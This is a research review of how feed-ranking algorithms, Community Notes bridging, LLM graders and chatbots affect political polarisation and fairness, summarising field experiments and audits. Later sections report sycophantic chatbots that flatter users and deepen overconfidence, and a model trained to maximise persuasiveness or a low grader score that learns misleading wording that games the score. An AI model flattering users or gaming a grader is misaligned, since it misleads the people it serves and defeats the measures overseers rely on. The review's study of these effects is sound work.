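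The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without being given the party they support. It adjusts the values of all the terms until its predictions fit the ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint values. It also penalises large values, five times more heavily for the note term than for the viewpoints. The algorithm therefore explains as much as it can by viewpoint, and a note gets a high note term only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

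Suppose all the raters are equally lenient, so their rater terms are zero, and the overall mean is 0.3. Raters on the left have viewpoint −1 and those on the right +1.

| | One-sided note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the left who approve | 80 of 80 | 32 of 40 |
| Raters on the right who approve | 0 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Total approval | 80 of 90 (89%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Note viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
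| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Outcome under the old 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Outcome under bridging | Not shown | Shown |

For the one-sided note, the formula has to give 1 on the left and 0 on the right. A note term of 0.2 and a note viewpoint of −0.5 do this, because 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. For the bridging note, both sides average 0.8, so the viewpoint is 0 and the note term is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. These figures leave out the penalties, which would change them slightly. In this simple case, the note term is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the overall mean, so the ten raters on the right together count as much as the 80 on the left.

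Volunteers rated one note at a time and did not have to estimate what the other side would think. The pattern appears because each person rates many notes and many people rate each note. The original algorithm used only raters with at least ten ratings and notes with at least five. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by a single contractor, so they could not support this analysis, though Community Alignment's comparisons come closer.

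### Does bridging work?

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In the main test, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw only the tweet. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. In an earlier survey, people found the notes chosen by the algorithm more helpful than those chosen by the baselines, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. In a randomised experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets the notes were attached to.

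The evidence on how bridging affected the volunteers is weaker. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the switch. Volunteers' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent judges rated the later notes higher on average, though with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. The switch wasn't randomised, and the pool of volunteers was growing at the same time. The viewpoints were estimated from ratings of notes, so a narrower divide doesn't mean the two sides liked each other more.

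Bridging leaves many notes unpublished. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Its simulations suggest that many helpful notes stay hidden even when all raters are honest, and that a small dishonest minority can suppress notes. Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm, so these problems may not be limited to X.

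Another weakness is that the formula allows only one line of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and a platform might not want to publish notes that split people over trust. But a developer who builds bridging around one divide can easily miss others.

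More raters would help in some places. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of the notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. After adjusting for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the main problem was a shortage of raters.

### What approval from both sides doesn't prove

Raters on both sides can be wrong about the same thing. Large groups may find a misleading note helpful if it fits what they already think, so Wojcik and colleagues measured whether notes changed people's beliefs as well as whether people liked them. Raters on the left and right can also approve a note that is unfair to a group with few raters on either side, such as recent immigrants.

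Approval across parties doesn't measure affective polarisation either, because the surveys asked whether people agreed with a tweet but not how they felt about the other party. Bridging may also have the least effect where feelings are strongest, because the most divisive posts are the hardest to agree on. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 13-country study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that Community Notes systematically left too much polarising content without notes around elections.

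*Bridging Systems (2023)* treats Community Notes as one example of a wider approach that could also apply to feeds and public consultations. A developer could use this approach for chatbots by rewarding responses that have a high note term. But that would still reward one response at a time, so the model could learn to give everyone whichever answer most people find acceptable.

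## Can a single text be scored for its contribution to polarisation?

A language model can score a single post for features that tend to make readers colder towards the other party. Experiments show that ranking social media posts by these scores changes how people feel, but no experiment of practical size could check the score of one post by itself. It is also unclear whether the method would work for chatbot answers.

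Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from attitudes that political scientists had already measured in surveys, rather than from bridging. "Societal objective function" is their term for a score used to optimise a ranking algorithm for a social goal, such as less hostility between parties, just as engineers usually optimise it for clicks.

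### From a survey to a score

The eight attitudes come from Voelkel and colleagues (2024), who tested 25 ways of reducing hostility and antidemocratic attitudes on about 32,000 Americans. Because that survey measured people's attitudes, Jia and colleagues adapted it to posts by rating how much each post would promote each attitude in its audience.

Predictions of this kind had proved too speculative for InstructGPT's labellers, but the researchers avoided much of the guesswork by writing a codebook that tied each rating to visible features of the text. For partisan animosity, coders looked for name-calling aimed at a party and for emotion or exaggeration. They rated a post 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one and 3 if it had both. The ratings for all eight attitudes were then added to give a total between 8 and 24.

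Two of the researchers coded 405 political Facebook posts this way. Their agreement was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had also written the codebook, so outsiders might agree less.

The researchers then turned the codebook into prompts for GPT-4. Each prompt contained the name and definition of one attitude and a list of features to look for, and GPT-4 had to give a rating from 1 to 3 with a reason. They refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's total scores agreed well with the coders' (0.78) and ranked the posts in a similar order (rank correlation 0.75). Agreement on the individual attitudes varied much more.

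| Attitude | Meaning | Agreement between GPT-4 and the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 0.81 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against them | 0.73 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working across party lines | 0.69 |
| Social distance | Avoiding personal contact with the other side | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 0.61 |
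| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Doubting facts that favour the other side | 0.51 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Overlooking undemocratic behaviour to elect one's own side | 0.32 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Giving up democratic principles for partisan gain | −0.09 |

The values in the last two rows are low partly because the coders gave 99% of the test posts a 1 on those attitudes, leaving almost no variation with which to measure agreement. But GPT-4 also rated about a quarter of the posts above 1 for support for undemocratic practices when the coders had not. Its instructions may explain this, because they allowed a 2 for name-calling or emotion even if the post supported nothing undemocratic. The total can therefore be useful for ranking even when some of its parts are unreliable.

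### Do the scores predict how readers feel?

Jia and colleagues tested the scores on readers before and after automating the scoring. In March 2023, they randomly assigned 1,380 supporters of the two main US parties to one of six feeds or to no feed. Each feed had 60 political posts, which people read for about seven minutes on average. Participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, and the researchers reversed the scale so that higher numbers meant more animosity.

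| What participants saw | Animosity compared with a feed ranked by engagement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Posts with high scores moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Posts with high scores replaced | −4.5 |
| Posts with high scores hidden behind a warning | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| A balance of liberal and conservative sources | −1.0 (could be chance) |

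Using the scores worked clearly better than ranking by engagement, while balancing the sources made little difference. But showing the newest posts first worked about as well as using the scores, so much of the benefit may come from no longer promoting the posts with the most likes, shares and comments.

In June 2023, the researchers repeated the test with 558 new participants. Compared with the engagement feed, animosity was 5.9 points lower when the coders' scores determined the ranking and 5.5 points lower when GPT-4's did. Replacing the coders with a language model therefore weakened the effect little, if at all. However, the test measured immediate reactions to an artificial feed that contained only politics, and most people's feeds contain much less of it.

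### A week on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that applied the method to feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's cooperation.

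The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* describes how the scoring system worked. Whenever a participant loaded the feed, a small classifier picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it expressed partisan animosity. The score was the number of yeses, and the system flagged posts that scored at least 4. About a third of the political posts in people's feeds were flagged.

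After three days without changes, the researchers ran two experiments side by side for a week. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it inserted extra flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

| Warmth towards the other party compared with the control group (0 to 100) | Less exposure | More exposure |
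|---|---|---|
| Survey after the experiment | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Short surveys within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

These figures are from the preprint. The published abstract gives the effect as two points in either direction. Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference between the parties.

The intervals for the final survey only just exclude zero, so either effect could be close to zero. The more convincing evidence is that two separate experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. They compare the effect to about three years of change in American polarisation, but they measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so the comparison is little evidence of lasting harm. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a ranking experiment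 that ran for six months.

The design also does not show how much of the effect came from hostility and how much from politics in general. All flagged posts were political, so moving them also changed the amount of politics in the feed. The earlier laboratory studies help separate the two, because every feed was entirely political and the ranking still mattered.

### What the participants noticed

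The researchers asked people afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, and 74.2% reported no effect. The share was nearly the same in all four groups. A classifier trained to predict from the comments whether someone had been in a treatment or control group performed at about chance level.

People could still report how angry they felt. When asked within the feed, those with less exposure gave ratings about five points lower than their control group, and those with more exposure about five points higher. But they didn't connect their anger with the ranking, and the researchers could only find the link by comparing groups. A user who doesn't know that a feed has made her colder towards the other party can't be expected to rate it lower for that.

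Engagement was no better a guide. The preprint found no statistically clear change in time on X, number of visits, likes or reposts, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. The preprint's averages point the same way (42 minutes a day, against 47 in the control group), so a small decline is plausible. If it is real, an algorithm that maximises engagement would favour the more hostile feed.

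The eight questions therefore detected something that neither users' comments nor their behaviour revealed. They could do this because other research supplied evidence that a single judgement can't. Voelkel and colleagues had already studied the attitudes in a large population, so the grader didn't need its own theory of what makes parties hostile. The experiments then tested whether posts with high scores made readers colder, and without them the score would only have been a plausible description of the text.

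The experiments don't support every part of the score equally. Reducing exposure to high-scoring posts made people warmer towards the other party, but it had no clear effect on support for undemocratic practices in the laboratory or, after correction for the number of tests, on any of the seven other attitudes measured on X. A high rating for "support for partisan violence" therefore describes what a post expresses, and the experiments give no good evidence that reading it makes people more violent. The researchers also didn't compare the eight questions with a simpler one, such as "Is this post hostile?", which might have worked just as well.

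### The score of a post and its effect on a reader

The contribution of one post to polarisation would be the average, over everyone who sees it, of

(warmth after a feed with the post) − (warmth after the same feed without it)

The score is calculated from the words alone, so it is the same for every reader, but the effect probably varies between readers. In Jia and colleagues' first study, replacing high-scoring posts reduced animosity mainly among people with weak party loyalties, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Readers may also react differently to attacks on their own party than to attacks on the other one. The X experiment can't show whether they do, because the extra posts came from the feeds of participants who supported the same party as the reader.

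No realistic experiment could measure the effect of one ordinary post. Participants on X saw roughly 17 flagged posts a day, so a 91% reduction meant they saw about 107 fewer over the week. If each contributed equally to the 2.11-point change, one post accounted for about 0.02 points. Thermometer ratings typically vary by about 22 points between people, so detecting a 0.02-point difference would take some 19 million readers in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier ratings would lower the number, but it would still be in the millions.

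It is also doubtful that each post contributes equally. On the same rough figures, the other experiment added only about four flagged posts a day, yet the change in warmth was just as large. Those posts were among the highest-scoring available, so each may have had a stronger effect. The similarity could also be due to chance, since the intervals are wide enough for the true effects to be proportional to exposure. The experiments confirm that shifting many high-scoring posts changes the average reader's warmth, but they don't identify which posts were responsible.

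### Irony, anger and the choice of categories

The grader will misinterpret some posts and score them wrongly. On X, it read the text of a post, any quoted post and the preview of a linked article. It had no access to the author's history or to jokes shared among their followers, so it could easily mistake a parody of a hostile post for a sincere one. Jia and colleagues warn that a language model may also misread the language of a particular community. If it missed hostility from one group and overreported it from another, a ranking based on its scores would treat the groups unequally.

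Legitimate anger is a harder problem, because the grader may understand the post perfectly. Suppose an official tries to close polling stations in areas that support the other party, and someone writes a furious post calling the official and his supporters crooks. The post defends democracy, but it contains name-calling and strong emotion. It may also count as a biased evaluation of facts, since the instructions for the X experiment included discussing "a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which covers much ordinary political argument.

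The threshold of four gives some protection to posts that only take a side, since that counts as one yes. But four of the categories tended to occur together: partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. An angry, one-sided post could therefore reach the threshold without supporting violence or anything undemocratic. Such a post might still make readers colder towards the other party, so its score may be right about polarisation. The question is then whether reducing polarisation is worth making justified anger less visible.

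Researchers can't decide which attitudes to measure by building a better grader. Jia and colleagues don't claim that their eight attitudes are the only ones that matter, and they suggest letting the public help choose the values that feeds promote. Their system also flagged a larger share of political posts in Republicans' feeds (34%) than in Democrats' (29%). This could reflect a real difference in what the two groups were shown, a bias in the grader, or both.

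How a platform uses the score also affects whether people accept it. In the first laboratory study, warnings on high-scoring posts made people feel that the platform threatened free speech, while moving the posts down did not. Jia told Northeastern University that, because of concerns about censorship, the team removed nothing from people's feeds on X. But people are unlikely to object to a change they can't see, so the lack of complaints about reordering is poor evidence that they would accept it.

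### From posts to chatbot answers

A developer could have an LLM grader answer the same eight questions about each of a chatbot's responses. Neither team tested this, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results would carry over. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who caution that findings from one social media platform may not hold even on another.

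Chatbots rarely call a party's supporters names, so most responses would probably get the lowest score. The scores would then barely distinguish between responses, as with the attitudes that hardly ever appeared in the Facebook posts. The more polarising responses might be polite. Suppose a user writes that everyone who votes for the other party is stupid, and the chatbot replies that his frustration is understandable and that he has clearly thought about this. The reply contains no insult, emotion or exaggeration, so a grader would have to read the user's message as well, and the codebook would need a new category for endorsing someone else's hostility.

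Chatbot answers are also private and tailored to the user. Thousands of people may see the same social media post, and others can contradict it in public. A chatbot can give a Democrat and a Republican different answers to the same question and leave both more certain that the other side has no case, even though each answer scores low for polarisation.

Training a model to get low scores adds a further difficulty, because the model would learn whatever wording produces them. That wording might be less contemptuous, or it might only leave out the name-calling. The evidence linking the score to readers' feelings comes from the experiment on X, where the extension sorted posts whose authors knew nothing about the score. The developer would therefore need to repeat the experiment with the trained model's own answers.

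## How are effects on polarisation measured across a population?

Researchers measure an effect on polarisation by changing what some randomly chosen people see, leaving a control group alone, and surveying both groups before and after. This gives a good estimate of how the change affects one person when nothing changes for everyone else. It is much harder to estimate what would happen if everyone got the change at once.

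### Comparing two changes

Suppose a researcher tests a new way of ranking posts during an election campaign. She measures affective polarisation as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a feeling thermometer.

| Average gap (points out of 100) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the new ranking | 40.0 | 41.5 | +1.5 |
| Control group | 41.0 | 44.0 | +3.0 |

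If she looked only at people with the new ranking, she would conclude that it made them more hostile. If she compared only the final surveys, she would conclude that the ranking reduced the gap by 2.5 points, although the groups already differed by one point at the start. Difference-in-differences subtracts one group's change from the other's: 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.5. The gap grew in both groups, but the new ranking seems to have prevented half of the growth.

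With thousands of people and several surveys, researchers usually fit an equation that does the same thing:

answer = the person's usual level + a shift shared by everyone at that survey + β × (1 if the person has the new ranking, 0 if not) + chance

Here β is the effect, −1.5 in the example. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking, and random assignment makes this plausible. The assumption can still fail if the ranking causes certain kinds of people to leave the study, because the two remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

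### What everyone else posts

An experiment on individuals doesn't change what their friends, favourite journalists or elected representatives post. Suppose the new ranking lowers a person's gap by 1.5 points by changing what she sees. If everyone had it, people might also write less hostile posts, which could lower everyone's gap by another two points. An experiment on a few thousand people would find only the 1.5-point reduction, while changing the whole platform would lower the gap by 3.5 points.

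This is interference, and it can also work in the other direction. If politicians discovered a form of hostility that the new ranking promoted, everyone's gap might rise by two points. Changing the whole platform would then increase polarisation by 0.5 points, even though the experiment found a reduction. Enrolling half of all users wouldn't solve the problem. The altered posts would reach both groups, so subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove much of the posts' effect.

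A platform can instead randomise whole regions, or clusters of people who mostly follow each other. Everyone in a region gets the same ranking, so the surveys also capture the effects of what neighbours post. The drawback is that people in the same region resemble each other, so each extra respondent adds less information. If n people take part, with m in each region, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

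independent people, where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between regions. With 200 regions, 1,000 respondents in each and ρ = 0.01, the 200,000 respondents are worth about 18,000. Surveying more people in the same regions could never raise this above 20,000. To detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations from a single survey, researchers would need about 43,000 independent people, and therefore more than 430 regions. A survey beforehand would reduce this number, but people also follow national figures, so effects would still leak between regions.

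Researchers can sometimes compare groups that gained access to a platform at different times. Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, so a student usually gained access at the same time as her classmates. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Braghieri and colleagues which found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That figure includes the effects of other students' use, but Facebook chose the order of the colleges, and the study was not about polarisation.

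### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. In separate experiments, they showed the newest posts first, limited reshared posts, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as robust null effects on polarisation and other political attitudes. A later experiment that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds also found no change in affective polarisation.

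Meta's results could mean that ranking algorithms have little to do with polarisation, but *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the experiments tested the wrong alternatives. Posts from the other side aren't necessarily conciliatory, and Jia and colleagues also found little benefit from balancing sources in the laboratory. However, showing the newest posts first reduced animosity in their all-political feeds but not on Facebook or Instagram, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect of changing the ranking.

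In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues also objected that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group's feed was unusual for part of the experiment. If these measures made that feed less harmful than normal, comparing it with a chronological feed would understate the harm of Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

The experiments remain good evidence that these changes have no large effect on individual users over a few months. They don't rule out very small effects. They also don't show that Facebook as a whole has no influence on polarisation, because the politicians, news outlets and friends in people's feeds were still writing for Facebook's usual algorithm.

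### Five ranking methods on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five methods of ranking social media feeds without help from any platform. The researchers selected three methods through a competition and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to apply the methods to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of randomly assigned participants during and after the 2024 US presidential campaign. The sample had 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729.

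| Ranking method | What it did | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported user experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 (could be chance) | −0.025 (could be chance) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 | −0.016 (could be chance) |
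| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 (could be chance) | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | −0.011 (could be chance) | −0.010 (could be chance) |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied political leanings | −0.044 | −0.068 |
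| All five together | | −0.027 | −0.038 |

The first two methods depend on judgements of single texts. Google had trained a language model on annotators' ratings of about 12,000 online comments, and the model scored each post separately for qualities such as compassion. The annotators didn't have to predict whether compassionate posts reduce hostility between parties, because the experiment tested that.

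The polarisation index combined the thermometer gap with how comfortable people were about having friends in each party. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 points, shrank by 1.5 points. The researchers found no clear effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. People spent about 19 more seconds a day on X, but 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit.

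Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation but also worsened user experience the most. A developer who relied on users' reports would probably have rejected Add News, one of the two methods that clearly reduced polarisation.

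### How much weight can the result bear?

The pooled estimate of −0.027 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. The 1.5-point change in the thermometer gap is less certain because its interval, from about −3.0 to +0.1, includes zero. Polarisation was also one of ten primary outcomes the researchers registered in advance. If none of the outcomes had changed, ten independent tests would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. However, four of the five methods were designed to reduce polarisation, so the researchers didn't just pick out a chance result afterwards.

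The researchers had also planned in advance to combine the five methods, which made it easier to detect a small effect. All five estimates pointed in the same direction, which makes the overall result more believable. But the average is taken over a mixture of methods that no platform would use, and the experiment was too small to establish which method works best, so Add News may not really be better than Diverse Approval.

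About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Treated and control participants completed the later surveys at almost the same rate, so dropout probably didn't create the effect, but the people who stayed may still differ from other users. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to get this sample, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

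The project lasted six months, but by the last survey nobody had used a new ranking for more than about four and a half months. Two ranking methods started in early September and the other three in October, and the researchers surveyed participants in the week before the November election and again in January. The main estimate combines both surveys, and more people answered the first, when they had used the new ranking for two months or less. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting effect than one would expect from a six-month project.

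The researchers compare their 1.5-point result with the 2.1-point effect that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but the 2.1 points are a rise in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points are a fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. About half of that fall seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party, so the comparable rise in warmth was probably less than one point. Whether cooling towards one's own party counts as progress depends on why one worries about polarisation.

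A platform might have a larger effect than the extension, which changed only desktop feeds. Participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on desktop. Stray and colleagues also expect that less polarised users would share posts that are less polarising, and that journalists and politicians would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive content. These predictions are reasonable, but they concern interference, which the experiment could not measure.

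Even a successful change can cause harm that a study of polarisation might not measure. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a similar extension to hide toxic posts for six weeks in a study of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding the same share of randomly chosen posts had no such effect, so the disruption itself was probably not the cause. People also became lonelier, perhaps because many of the hidden posts came from people they knew. The method in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that moved toxic posts down had no clear effect on well-being. Hiding posts may be more harmful than demoting them, or the smaller study may have overestimated the harm. The toxicity classifier was trained on annotators' labels, and even if those labels were all correct, they might not have shown how people would feel when the posts were hidden.

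### Persuasion and polarisation

Research on chatbots and politics often measures persuasion, which is a change in a person's opinion in the direction the chatbot argues for. Suppose two parties' supporters average 30 and 70 on an opinion scale from 0 to 100, and a chatbot moves each person five points. The distance between the parties stays at 40 if everyone moves to the left, falls to 30 if everyone moves towards the middle, and rises to 50 if everyone moves towards the nearer end.

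There is strong evidence that chatbots can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive and different prompts up to 27%, but these methods also made the models' claims less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

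*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That brought them closer to Harris's supporters. If the same chatbot had talked only to Harris's supporters, it might have moved the two sides further apart. The effect on a population therefore depends on who talks to which chatbot. Researchers usually assign people to chatbots at random, while ordinary users choose for themselves.

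### Chatbots that speak for the other side

Several experiments have used chatbots to reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In one study, 500 Democrats and Republicans discussed environmental policy with it for ten minutes, and their warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. That study had no control group. In another that did, Democrats who had talked to a chatbot playing a Republican rated Republicans at 29 on average, while those who had discussed cats and dogs or played a video game rated them at 17.

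The chatbot seems to have worked mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs. Democrats believed that Republicans cared much less about environmentally friendly products than they did. The views the chatbot expressed were more extreme than those of real Republicans, but still closer to the truth than Democrats' assumptions. People whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer.

The effect also extended to behaviour. In a further study, 67% of those who had talked to the chatbot about immigration chose a real conversation with someone from the other party over three minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 61% of the control group. But when the researchers surveyed people again a week later, most of the added warmth had gone. The effect had fallen from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05, and an effect that small could easily be due to chance.

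In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's party independently of its opinions. They asked 1,983 people to describe their position on an issue, then assigned each person a chatbot that belonged to either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group had a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

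| Chatbot | Affective polarisation compared with an agreeing chatbot from one's own party | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | More warmth towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | Less warmth towards one's own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | More warmth towards the other party |

The last result disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. At least four weeks later, none of the three chatbots had a detectable effect on affective polarisation. Participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, although discussion quality was as good or better. A chatbot trained on satisfaction ratings would probably learn to avoid these conversations.

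Changes of opinion may last longer than changes in feelings. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that chatbots which argued for more moderate positions had effects that lasted at least a month. The chatbots did about as well as paid humans or a fixed text, so the arguments may matter more than the conversation. But how a chatbot argues can still affect feelings. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) found that chatbots that challenged people's views brought opinions closer together, while those that listened more receptively did more to reduce dislike.

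### Chatbots that agree with the user

The researchers designed those chatbots to challenge people, while ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested four language models on four political topics with 3,285 people. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports their warning that people's preference for flattering chatbots may create "echo chambers", and notes that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. However, Rathje, Ye and colleagues had to make the models unusually flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments.

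In an experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann found that discussing decisions with a standard model reduced polarisation. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, and whether to support a public policy. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot before making a final choice, while others decided without one. The researchers measured polarisation as the distance between the average choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions.

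The chatbot reduced this distance by 0.22 standard deviations, although it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. A more flattering version lost much of this benefit, but still didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% thought the chatbot would increase polarisation.

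This is a useful test of what scores on single responses can predict. The chatbot's answers were biased towards the user, as a grader could have recognised. The scores also helped predict where the benefit would be smaller, because people moved less towards each other in tasks where the first response was more supportive. But inferring from the bias that the chatbot drove people apart would have been a mistake, because overall it brought them closer together. Apparently, it also gave them enough new information to outweigh the flattery.

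Unlike participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study rated the more flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable. Flattery may have appealed to them less because they were making decisions about money and policy rather than defending themselves after a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices, so their result doesn't show whether people disliked their political opponents any less.

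### Months of ordinary use

Most of these conversations lasted minutes, and the researchers chose the subject. People who use a chatbot every day mostly ask about other things, and the chatbot may remember their views from earlier conversations. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month experiment, says that nobody has adequately tested whether moderation or flattery prevails in real use over a politically meaningful period.

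Such an experiment would still miss interference if it randomised individuals. For example, politicians may use a chatbot to write speeches that millions hear. The experiments on hostility also compared chatbots given different instructions, rather than chatbots trained on different kinds of human feedback, so no study has measured whether training a model on annotators' judgements of single responses makes a population more polarised.

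## How is unfairness measured across many outputs?

Unequal treatment is easier to measure than polarisation because researchers can often find it by comparing a model's outputs, without surveying readers. They need many outputs because unfairness usually depends on what someone else would have received. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Any one employer might have had a good reason to reject Lakisha, but the totals showed discrimination.

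### Replaying a request under another name

OpenAI's name-swapping audit of ChatGPT uses the same idea. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations, and at the time of the study it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. This let the researchers replay real requests under different names. To look for gender stereotypes, they did the following:

1. They collected 1.1 million English requests from paying users and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.
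2. For each request, they generated responses under two female and two male names, which gave four pairs to compare.
3. They asked an LLM grader, GPT-4o, whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. They repeated the question with the responses in the opposite order.
4. They subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

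The researchers didn't tell the grader who had received which response. When they initially included this information, the grader called nearly any difference between the responses a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the recipient labels.

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. One request was about projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. But in another 25% the answers are reversed, so the net rate is zero. When the name does affect a two-way choice like this, the net rate equals the gap between the groups. For example, if women get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the net rate is 20%.

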